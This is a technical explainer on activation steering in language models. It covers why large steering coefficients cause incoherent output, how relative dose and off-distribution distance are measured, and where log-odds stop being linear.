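# Why strong activation steering breaks language models: off-distribution activations and saturating nonlinearities

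## Steering vectors, the residual stream and the size of a push

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. It adds a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes between input and output, which shifts the text towards, for example, cheerfulness, refusal or talk of weddings. A coefficient sets the strength. Over a modest range, a larger coefficient gives more of the intended effect. Past that range, often after only a small further increase, the model repeats words, writes incoherent sentences or produces text unrelated to the prompt.

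### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Inside the model, each position in the sequence has its own vector of d numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that much steering research uses, d is 4,096. The vector starts as an embedding, a stored list of numbers for the token at that position, and each of the model's 32 layers then adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and position is an activation, written h here. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, set out the standard form of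 one layer, or transformer block, which comes to this:

```
a = Attention(Norm(h))       h' = h + a
m = MLP(Norm(h'))            h_next = h' + m
```

Norm rescales a vector to a roughly standard size, which discards its original length. Attention carries information between positions, with each head taking a weighted average over the current and earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Both components work on a normalized copy of the stream but add their output to the stream itself, which nothing rescales between layers.

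After the last block comes one more normalization and then the unembedding, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

```
y = W · Norm(h_last)         p(z) = exp(y_z) / Σ exp(y_z')
```

The numbers y are the logits, one per token, and the second formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

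### Building the vector and adding it

Steering changes one thing in this computation. At a chosen layer it replaces h by

```
h ← h + αv
```

where v is the steering vector and α the coefficient. The usual recipe for v is a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts that show the target concept and on texts that do not, records the activations at the chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

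```
v = mean(h over positive texts) − mean(h over negative texts)
```

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. If the model represents the concept as a direction in activation space, a common hypothesis, v should point roughly along that direction. But v will also contain any other systematic difference between the two sets, such as length or formality.

Papers differ in how they compute v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 500 responses of 300 tokens from a model told to display a trait, sampled 500 more as negatives, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used 50 texts on each side. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, paired each question with two opposite answers and recorded the activation only at the position that carries the answer. The method goes back to Turner, Thiergart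 and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, who called it activation addition and computed v from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient" and added the result at one layer, at a subset of the token positions.

How strongly a given α steers the model depends on which token positions receive the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add v at every position of the prompt, Raj adds it from the start of the answer, and Fan and colleagues add it at each generation step. A vector added only to the prompt can influence later tokens only through attention, whereas one added at every step also acts directly on each new prediction.

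Each block adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so the push remains in the stream to the end of the network. The final normalization receives h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of what the layers after the injection add. Those layers take the altered stream as input, so R(α) also changes with α.

### Relative dose

Turner and colleagues note that their coefficients are typically below 15. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries with coefficients between −5 and 5, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues plot coefficients up to 200 in some figures. We can't tell from these coefficients alone which study steered hardest, because steering moves an activation by α‖v‖, the coefficient times the length of the steering vector, and that length depends on how the researcher built the vector. Fan and colleagues compared difference-of-means vectors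 with vectors taken from a trained classifier. On two of their three models, the classifier vectors needed coefficients about 20 times larger for a comparable effect. On the third, the classifier vectors needed coefficients more than 20 times smaller than they did on the other two.

The activations also differ in length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that their length grows with model size, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that it varies with depth and between model families, so the same α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

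In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) report a result that is hard to interpret for this reason. They built vectors meant to move a model's answers towards more demanding kinds of thinking. A coefficient that gave fluent text at layer 5 gave doubled words at layer 20 ("Also also the graph graph"). Late layers may tolerate less disturbance, as they concluded, but the same α also very probably meant a longer vector at layer 20. This is because their vectors are differences between averages, and they found that the averages for neighbouring levels of thinking move apart with depth. One would need the length of the activations at both layers to tell the two explanations apart.

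The remedy is to express the push as a fraction of the thing it pushes. The relative dose is

```
g = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖
```

with the absolute value of α where the coefficient is negative. Figures in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that takes both images and text, make a convenient example. At layers 22 to 24 the average activation there has a length between 244 and 391, and the steering vectors have lengths between 33 and 59. Taking the low end of both, α = 1 gives g = 33/244, or about 0.14, and it takes a coefficient of about 7.4 to reach g = 1. In the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average activation that Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, measured has a length of only 11.6. A vector of length 33 would be a relative dose of 2.8 there, twenty times as much.

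A dose can also be described as a rotation of the activation. If v is perpendicular to h, a dose of 0.14 rotates the activation by about 8 degrees, and a dose of 1 rotates it by 45 degrees.

Researchers compute the denominator in two ways. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the vector to each activation's own length, so every position receives the same g. Raj and Luo and colleagues divide by an average length instead. With a fixed α, a position with a shorter-than-average activation then receives a larger g than the one reported. How much this matters depends on the model. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that, in most layers, activation lengths vary much more from prompt to prompt in Gemma models than in Llama and Qwen models.

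Relative dose lets us compare the size of pushes across experiments, but it leaves out direction, so pushes with the same g can have different effects. Raj compared each steering vector with random vectors of equal length, and hence equal g, and found that the steering vectors changed the target behaviour far more. There is also no single value of g at which models break. *FearCaut-Qwen* avoids scaling its vectors to the full length of the activation because this was expected to push the model far outside its training distribution and produce degenerate text, while Luo and colleagues observe that their vectors often need to be at least as long as the activation to work.

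### Measuring the response

A dose-response curve plots some measure of the output against α or g. Fan and colleagues drew such curves from 1.4 million generations, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts on three small models. As α rises, the share of outputs that lack the concept falls steadily, and the share that fail to answer the prompt coherently rises steadily. The share that express the concept in a coherent answer first rises and then falls.

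The shape of a curve depends on what it measures. A concept score measures whether the target concept appears in the text, or how strongly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for instance, sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, had a second language model judge yes or no whether the concept appeared in each, and used the share of yes answers as the score. Luo and colleagues had their completions graded from 0 to 2.

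Log-odds can be computed without generating text. For two candidate tokens A and B, they are log(p(A)/p(B)), which equals the difference between the two logits, y_A − y_B, because the softmax denominator cancels. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* uses a contrast of this kind, comparing tokens related to Paris with tokens related to Tokyo on neutral prompts. Log-odds are better than probabilities for detecting an effect proportional to steering strength, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 and log-odds do not. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also use the name "log-odds" for a related quantity, M(z), which is the average log-probability of token z after the positive texts minus its average after the negative ones. In the simplified model behind their theory, which has no normalization and no layers after the injection, M(z) is the rate at which the logit of z rises with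 α, up to a constant shared by all tokens.

Cross-entropy measures damage to prediction in general. It is the average of −log p(next token) over a body of existing text, and the usual quantity to plot is the increase over the unsteered model:

```
ΔCE(α) = CE(steered) − CE(unsteered)
```

Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed it on a million tokens of web text. The choice of text matters because steering towards a topic can improve prediction on that topic. Turner and colleagues found that a wedding vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings without making it worse at predicting other sentences.

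Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Some papers score ordinary text with the steered model, as Turner and colleagues did, while others score the steered model's output with the unsteered model, and the results are not interchangeable. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method and discards outputs with a perplexity above e⁵ (about 148), outputs of fewer than five tokens, and outputs in which one token occurs more than 15 times in a row. The last rule is useful because a loop becomes easy to predict once it is under way and can have low perplexity.

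A finer measure of repetition is Distinct-2, the number of different two-word (or two-character) sequences in a text divided by the total number of such sequences. Lower values mean more repetition. Coherence is usually rated by a judge, in most cases another language model. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the judge's labels agreed with human annotators' labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

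Braun and colleagues report several of these measures for summaries they steered towards simpler language. The judged scores run from 0 to 1.

| Coefficient | Judged simplicity | Judged fluency | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

By a dose of 0.5, simplicity is about as high as it gets and fluency is still intact. Fluency falls mostly between 1 and 2. A breakdown threshold is the dose at which a chosen measure crosses a chosen cutoff, so it depends on both the measure and the cutoff. Here, requiring fluency of at least 0.9 puts the threshold between 1 and 1.5, while requiring 0.5 puts it between 1.5 and 2.

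Fan and colleagues show the effect of different steering strengths on one prompt, "What is machine learning?", using a vector meant to produce emojis. When the push is too weak, the model opens with an ordinary definition, that machine learning is a subset of artificial intelligence, and uses no emojis. At a working strength, the same sentence appears with emojis in it. When the push is too strong, the output is only a row of emojis.

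## What it means for an activation to leave the training distribution

Relative dose compares the size of the steering change with the size of the original activation. It does not measure whether the resulting activation resembles those the later layers received during training. To judge that, we need a reference distribution, meaning the activations that ordinary text produces at the same layer. Researchers rarely have the activations from training, so they run the finished model on a sample of text. Luo and colleagues, for example, recorded a billion activations from web pages.

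A steered activation can differ from activations in the training distribution in its length, in how far it lies along the steering direction, and in the combination of features it contains. These should be measured separately, because steering can make one extreme while leaving another in its normal range.

### Length

The measure for length is the norm ratio, the length after steering divided by the length before:

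```
‖h + αv‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + 2g·cos θ + g²)
```

where θ is the angle between h and v. If they are perpendicular, a dose of 0.14 lengthens the activation by 1%, a dose of 0.5 by 12% and a dose of 1 by 41%.

Whether a 12% change in length is large depends on how much lengths normally vary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports that, three quarters of the way through the network, the standard deviation of the lengths at generated tokens is 12.5% of the mean in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 21% in Gemma 2 9B. A dose of 0.5 therefore changes the length by about one standard deviation in the Llama model, and a dose of 1 changes it by a little over three. In the Gemma model, a dose of 1 changes it by about two.

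Over all the tokens of a prompt, the same figure is 140% for the Llama model and 479% for Qwen2.5 7B, mostly because activations at the first few positions, especially the first, are on a different scale from the rest. Including them in the average can overstate the typical length and so understate the dose. For example, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the average length in a Qwen model was 1,577 over prompt positions, including the opening tokens of the chat template, but only about 840 at the positions where the model writes its answer. If the average is taken as 1,577, a push of length 1,000 is a dose of 0.63, which should give a norm ratio of about 1.18. The measured ratio was 1.57, which fits the dose of 1.19 calculated from the 840 average.

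Some researchers use measures of this kind to test whether an activation has left the distribution. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a study of networks that plan routes, assesses "off-manifold" effects by the norm ratio, the cosine between the steered and original activations, and the relative size of the push. At the strongest setting these were 1.16, 0.90 and 0.50. The third measure can be calculated from the first two, and none of them involves a comparison with other activations. The three numbers could therefore be the same whether activations often vary along the direction of the push or never do.

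### Distance along the steering direction

The second measure makes that comparison. It is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the activation's projection on v differs from the average projection:

```
z = (v̂·h − mean of v̂·h) / σ_v
```

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, and σ_v is the standard deviation of v̂·h over ordinary activations. Steering adds α‖v‖/σ_v to z.

A push can move an activation many standard deviations along the steering direction v while every coordinate still looks normal. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one, so its length is about √4096 = 64. A push of length 32, a dose of 0.5, that spreads evenly over the coordinates moves each one by 32/√4096 = 0.5, or half a standard deviation. The projection on v also has a standard deviation of one, but it moves by the full 32, because the coordinates'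 ordinary fluctuations mostly cancel in the projection while the 4,096 shifts all add up.

Under these assumptions, a dose of g moves each coordinate by g standard deviations and the projection by g√d. The figures below also assume normally distributed coordinates and a push perpendicular to the activation.

| Relative dose | Norm ratio | Coordinates within 3 standard deviations | Shift along v, in standard deviations |
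|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 0 |
| 0.14 | 1.01 | 99.7% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 99.4% | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 97.7% | 64 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 84.1% | 128 |

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so they are not isotropic. Their lengths vary by 12.5% in Llama, but would vary by only about 1% if they were like those in the example. The variance along v is v̂ᵀΣv̂, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between coordinates. If the total variance stays the same, a random direction still has variance one on average, so 32 remains a fair estimate for a random push.

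The number of standard deviations is usually lower for a steering vector, because a difference-of-means vector v points from one group of real activations to another, and the gap between the groups adds variance along v. Suppose v has length 8, an eighth of the activation's length, which is close to the proportion in *FearCaut-Qwen*, and each group has a standard deviation of one along v. In a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the standard deviation of the projections is √(1 + 4²), or about 4.1, so the push of 32 is about 8 standard deviations. In a general sample where only 1% of the texts show the concept, the standard deviation is about 1.3, so the same push is about 25 standard deviations. The figure therefore depends on what we count as ordinary text, and it could be well above 32 for a direction along which activations hardly vary.

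Another natural unit is the discriminability index d′, the distance between the two groups' means along v divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. Adding a difference-of-means vector once moves an activation by the distance between the means, so a coefficient of α moves it by α·d′ within-group standard deviations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that d′ takes almost no extra computation, since it uses the same activations that produced v. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets that behaviours with better separation along this line are easier to steer reliably. The same α therefore moves activations further from their usual range, in standard deviations, for these behaviours than for behaviours that steer poorly.

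In *FearCaut-Qwen*, a push equal in length to the activation takes a coefficient of about seven. Starting from the neutral average, that push would move an activation to the average for frightening scenes and then about six times that distance beyond it.

### The combination of features

An activation can have an ordinary length and an ordinary value on every feature, yet combine those values in a way that almost never occurs. For example, a feature for "this text is in French" and a feature for "the next word is French" might each have variance one and have a correlation of 0.95. A value of +2 on both is unremarkable. Values of +2 on the first and −2 on the second are just as normal for each feature alone, but the two almost never differ by that much.

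The Mahalanobis distance detects this:

```
D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)
```

with μ the average activation. It amounts to a z-score along each independent direction of variation, squared and summed. In the French example D is 2.0 for the usual combination and 12.6 for the unusual one.

For a model with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A few hundred texts are enough to build a steering vector, but far too few to estimate and invert Σ. The sum also runs over every direction, so a large shift in one of them can barely change the total. In the isotropic example, a dose of 0.14 moves the projection on v by 9 standard deviations but raises D by less than one of its own standard deviations.

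The distance also works best if activations form a single ellipsoidal cloud. *Genesis Steering* (2026) explicitly assumes this shape, which makes activations with equal D equally likely. If activations formed a ring, the centre would have a D of zero even though no activations lie there.

A learned model of activations can avoid the assumption. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data, on their billion activations. Such a model can in principle give the likelihood of any activation. They checked it with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was 5.93 between generated and real activations and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. An ellipsoid with the right mean and covariance would also do well on this test,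 so we can't conclude from the score that the diffusion model learned any finer shape. Better evidence comes from a second test, in which they mixed real activations with noise, had the diffusion model restore them and put the results back into the language model. This raised the language model's loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large set of separate features.

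But their model evaluates each token position separately, so an activation typical of wedding articles would count as ordinary even in the middle of a tax form. Steering towards weddings can produce this mismatch, and a measure that doesn't use the surrounding text can't detect it.

### Checking one coordinate at a time

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, reports one of the few direct checks of whether steered activations stay in distribution. Shi steered a Qwen2.5 model, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, along a direction that separates moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. Coefficients of 40 to 60 corresponded to relative doses of 0.09 to 0.14. At a coefficient of 60, 94.2% of the steered coordinates lay within three standard deviations of their unsteered means, and Shi concluded that the intervention stayed in-distribution.

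A pushed activation could pass this check and still be far outside its usual range along v. In the isotropic case with 3,584 coordinates, a dose of 0.14 moves the projection onto v by about 8 standard deviations, and even a push with the same norm as the activation would leave 97.7% of the coordinates in range. The check also misses unusual combinations of values, because it tests each coordinate separately.

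The 94.2% figure is lower than expected. If the coordinates were normally distributed and a push of this size were spread evenly, about 11 of the 3,584 coordinates should fall outside the range, but about 208 did. Extreme values may also be common in unsteered activations, which could be checked by repeating the count on them. The push was also probably uneven, because Shi trained a classifier on standardized coordinates and then divided each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation. This gave coordinates that normally vary little a larger share of the push.

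Alternatively, the dose may have been larger than 0.14. Shi's figure is based on an average activation length of 430, compared with about 50 in the unquantized model. Shi attributes the difference to 4-bit quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, but quantization seems unlikely to make activations eight times longer. The average could instead be high because it included the very long activation at the first position. If the length at the steered position was really about 50, the dose was 1.2, and an evenly spread push of that size would leave about 96% of the coordinates in range. Measuring the length at that position would test this conjecture.

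### The doses researchers use

Shi's reported doses are at the low end. Raj fixed the dose at 0.20 to compare layers and models on equal terms. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses doses up to 0.29 in a Llama model, 0.52 in a Gemma model and 0.63 in the Qwen model, measured by prompt averages. The same Qwen dose is 1.19 when measured where the model writes its answer. Luo and colleagues often needed doses of about 1 or more.

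Steering can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text even at doses chosen to preserve its abilities. Raj selected 56 settings that kept the estimated drop in accuracy on three benchmarks within three percentage points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text still rose by 6.6% on average, and the rise in loss was strongly correlated with dose (rank correlation 0.82).

### The manifold hypothesis

Many papers describe strong steering as pushing activations "off the manifold". A manifold here is a surface, possibly curved, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, state the idea formally. For each layer there is a low-dimensional set M such that, for inputs x that the model handles stably,

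```
Pr[ distance(h(x), M) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ
```

The first assumption is that all but a small fraction δ of ordinary activations lie within ε of M. The second is that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from M.

The strength of the first assumption depends on ε and on the dimension of M. Any set of activations satisfies it if ε is large enough. In the isotropic example, nearly every activation lies within 67 of the origin, so M could be a single point if ε is 67. The assumption is informative only if ε is small compared with the ordinary spread of activations. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave the geometry unspecified.

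Low dimension and curvature don't imply each other. If M were a flat plane that contained the direction v, steering along v would never move the activation off the plane, although it could still move it to a part of the plane that no text produces. The isotropic activations all lie close to a sphere of radius 64, which is curved but has 4,095 dimensions.

The clearest evidence for curved structure comes from narrow, cyclic concepts. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the days of the week lie on a circle in activation space and that activations form helices when models do modular arithmetic. On a circle with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from any day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*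 (2026) tests how leaving the curve affects outputs, using questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a surface fitted to the activations gave outputs close to the model's natural ones, while steering in a straight line did not. This is good evidence that curvature matters for days of the week, but it does not establish that traits such as cheerfulness, or activations on text in general, have a similar shape.

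Raval and colleagues looked for curvature in broader concepts, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation to a few numbers and decode it again. For 500 pairs of activations per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path between the two, measured through the decoder, by the straight-line distance between their compressed versions. Many ratios were well above one, which they took as evidence against a flat geometry.

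The ratio rises with curvature on artificial data, but other things can raise it too. It divides a distance in activation space by a distance in the compressed space, so a flat space that the decoder stretched threefold would also give a ratio of three. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree, which probably contain little data.

An activation can also be defined as off-manifold, without reference to a surface, if no prompt produces it exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces such an activation. But the proof applies to pushes of any size, because prompts produce only countably many activations, which leaves out almost every point in a continuous space. Small pushes usually leave the text coherent, so being off-manifold in this sense cannot be what breaks the model.

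### Inferring the cause from the symptom

It is circular to conclude that an activation is off-manifold because the text came out badly, and then to explain the bad text by the activation being off-manifold. Shi, for instance, found that the effect of steering stopped growing steadily at coefficients above 60 and called this regime likely out-of-distribution, based only on the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues fit a curve for the decline in reliability to the model's output probabilities, without measuring any activation's distance from M. The curve fits well, but any mechanism that makes outputs deteriorate smoothly as steering strength increases could produce a similar one.

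The solution is to define distance using only unsteered activations, then test whether it predicts breakdown better than the dose does. No study described here has run that test in full, but some results suggest that distance alone would be a poor predictor. A random vector usually moves an activation further out, in standard deviations, than a difference-of-means vector of the same length. Yet Raj's random vectors barely changed the target behaviour. Shi's classifier direction likewise had more than twice the effect of two random directions of equal length.

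*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* describes an experiment that rotates only the part of a steered activation perpendicular to the steering direction. This changes the combination of features but keeps the length and the projection on v fixed. Perplexity was lowest with no rotation in almost every case, so the combination matters in its own right. But rotating towards a random direction did the least harm, and rotating towards the directions in which activations vary most did the most. We would expect the opposite if harm increased with Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step in a high-variance direction as less unusual. The later layers seem to be more sensitive to some directions than to others, so an activation's distance from ordinary ones can explain at most part of the breakdown.

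## Where the effect of steering stops being linear

Researchers often describe the effect of moderate steering as linear, but they can mean different things. They may mean that the log-odds of the target behaviour rise in proportion to α, that a single layer's output changes by the amount its first derivatives predict, or that a push at one layer moves the activations many layers later in proportion to its size. Each claim holds over its own range of steering strengths, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, log-odds can rise linearly with α in a model whose later activations hardly respond to small pushes.

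### The error in a linear approximation

Let F be anything the model computes after the injection, such as the output of the next layer, a later activation or a log-odds. A Taylor expansion splits its response into parts:

```
F(h + αv) = F(h) + α·Jv + (α²/2)·H[v,v] + higher-order terms
```

J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of first derivatives of F at h, so Jv is the rate at which F changes at h as the activation moves along v. H[v,v] is the second derivative along v, or how fast that rate changes. F is approximately linear in α as long as the terms after α·Jv are negligible.

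If the Jacobian changes by at most K per unit of distance, those terms add up to at most (K/2)·α²‖v‖². Dividing by the size of the linear term, and writing the push as a relative dose, gives

```
error / linear term ≤ K·g·‖h‖ / (2·‖Jv̂‖)
```

This bound on the relative error grows in proportion to the dose. How soon the error matters depends on the curvature K and the initial slope ‖Jv̂‖. The response can stay close to linear up to a large dose if the initial slope is steep, but even slight curvature soon outweighs the linear term if the slope is close to zero. So we shouldn't expect the linear regime to end at the same value of g for every direction, even at a single layer of a single model.

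Whether the effect is linear also depends on the choice of F. Suppose the log-odds of an answer start at −4 and rise by exactly one for each unit of α. The effect is then linear in log-odds but not in probability, which rises from 1.8% to 4.7% at α = 1, whereas extrapolating from its slope at α = 0 gives 3.6%.

### Choosing between two answers

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the claim about log-odds on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say a given statement and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Examples in a prompt also push a model towards a behaviour, so they put up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt, each with the answer that fits the persona. Their formula adds the two influences:

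```
log-odds of the persona's answer = aα + b + γN^s
```

N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and s are constants fitted to the data, with s below one because each further example has less effect. The steering term is linear in α on the assumption that a linear classifier, w·h plus a constant, can read the persona from the activation h. Adding αv to h then adds α(w·v) to the classifier's output, whatever the value of h.

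The formula predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was also 0.98 for a Qwen model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.97 for a Gemma model. These results are good evidence that steering and examples add up in log-odds, but weaker evidence that log-odds change linearly with steering strength, because a correlation between probabilities is insensitive to errors near 0 and 1. For example, a predicted probability of 98% and a measured one of 99.8% differ by only 1.8 percentage points, but their log-odds are 3.9 and 6.2.

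The effect is also linear only over a limited range. In the Llama model, it was linear for coefficients between −3 and 3 on three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two about moral nihilism. These are difference-of-means vectors, so a coefficient of 1 moves the activations by the distance between the two groups' averages. Bigelow and colleagues chose these ranges because behaviour still changed in a single direction within them. They had also tried coefficients up to 10 in magnitude, and at the largest ones the probability of the persona's answer returned to 0.5, even with very long prompts full of examples.

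The average of 0.5 could arise because a very strong push fixes the probability of "Yes" at the same value q for every question. The persona's answer is "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so it would have probability q on one half and 1 − q on the other, which averages to 0.5 for any q. Even a model that always answered "Yes" with complete confidence would average 0.5, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model is undecided.

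The breakdown came at a larger coefficient for narcissism than for the other personas, and narcissism also responded least to small coefficients. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the signal for this persona is weaker. A shorter steering vector would also produce both effects, since the same coefficient would then change the activations less.

### If log-odds stayed linear for ever

The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows what steering would do if log-odds never left the straight line. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by W to get the logits, with no layers or normalization in between. Each concept is a set of tokens, each context contains tokens from one concept only, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept. They also assume that the model has learned the next-token probabilities perfectly. Steering then multiplies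 each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales:

```
p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z')·exp(αM(z'))
```

M(z) is the difference in average log-probability introduced earlier, so the log-odds between two tokens A and B change by exactly α(M(A) − M(B)) at any steering strength.

The probabilities themselves behave differently. Differentiating the formula gives

```
dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − average M)
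```

where the average weights each token by its current probability. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising. A token therefore gains probability while its M is above the average and loses it once the average has overtaken it. This is the first of their theorems: most tokens rise to a single peak and then fall. The tokens with the highest M are the exception on one side and rise throughout, and those with the lowest M fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it.

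In an invented example, "happy" has a probability of 1% in some context, "ecstatic" has 0.01%, and all other words share the rest. M is 1 for "happy", 2 for "ecstatic" and 0 for the others.

| α | Log-odds, "happy" against other words | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both together | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 2 | −2.6 | 6.9% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.05 |
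| 4 | −0.6 | 29.8% | 16.3% | 46.0% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 31.7% | 47.1% | 78.8% | 1.49 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 18.9% | 76.4% | 95.4% | 3.00 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 3.2% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 6.74 |

"Happy" peaks near α = 4.6, with a third of the probability, and then gives way to "ecstatic". Their combined probability follows an S-shaped curve, as a second theorem states for the target concept in general. But even in this example, the concept's log-odds are not linear. They rise by 2.1 between α = 0 and α = 2 and by 3.8 between α = 6 and α = 8, because "ecstatic", which has the larger M, has become the more likely word. The log-odds between two tokens, like "Yes" and "No", are exactly linear in α, but those of a concept that many words can express are only roughly so.

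The third theorem concerns cross-entropy. For one context, the increase is

```
ΔCE = log Σ p(z)·exp(αM(z)) − α·(average M at α = 0)
    = (α²/2)·(variance of M) + higher-order terms
```

The terms proportional to α cancel because the model starts out with perfect predictions, so any change makes them worse. When α is near zero, the damage therefore grows with α². The range where this holds can be short. In the example, the quadratic term is about 0.005α², which gives 0.02 at α = 2, less than half the true increase.

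By α = 8, almost all the probability in the example is on a single word, even though nothing in the example saturates and the log-odds between any two tokens are still linear in α. So some symptoms of strong steering can be explained without nonlinear layers. If logits keep growing in proportion to α, the softmax alone will eventually make the model pick the same few concept words after any prompt. The simplified model does not explain outputs in which the concept disappears again, or a return to chance like the one Bigelow and colleagues found.

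### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, using 12 concepts. They first tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. As α increased, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. Some rise was to be expected because the tokens were chosen for being likely at α = 200, so the fall is a better test of the predictions.

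The tokens that became most likely generally had extreme values of M when steering was applied at the final layer, but generally not when it was applied at middle layers. We would expect this if the layers after the injection, which the theory leaves out, change which tokens steering makes more likely.

The prediction of an S-shaped curve for concepts held less well, and they describe it as partially verified, true more often than false. The fit was worst in early layers, and concepts such as lying gave less clean curves than concepts such as joy. Some of the irregularity came from the measurement. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the score rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge model scored as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of that rise. In other cases the most likely next token was a dash or a full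 stop, and the text degenerated without expressing the concept.

Cross-entropy on web text was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model. This supports the claim that general prediction is best without steering, but it is a weak test of the formula because almost any smooth curve looks quadratic near its minimum. The theorem also doesn't rule out improvements on particular kinds of text, such as the wedding sentences that Turner and colleagues used, because real models are not perfectly trained. At large α, cross-entropy levelled off in the real models but keeps rising in the simplified model, a difference that comes from normalization.

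### How the line bends in real models

Xu and colleagues followed log-odds beyond the straight part. For each question they took one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, and computed the probability of each complete answer under the steered model. From these they calculated two quantities:

```
preference = log P(A₊) − log P(A₋)
utility    = log[ (P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋)) ]
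```

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours, and utility measures how likely it is to give either of them. The experiments steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen2.5 7B at layer 14, using questions about psychopathy, questions about power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench.

As the coefficient grew in either direction, preference typically changed linearly at first, then passed through a transitional region where the trend altered, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero, declined gradually on either side, and then levelled off too. In some cases utility peaked slightly to one side of zero, which again suggests that light steering can help an imperfect model on particular text.

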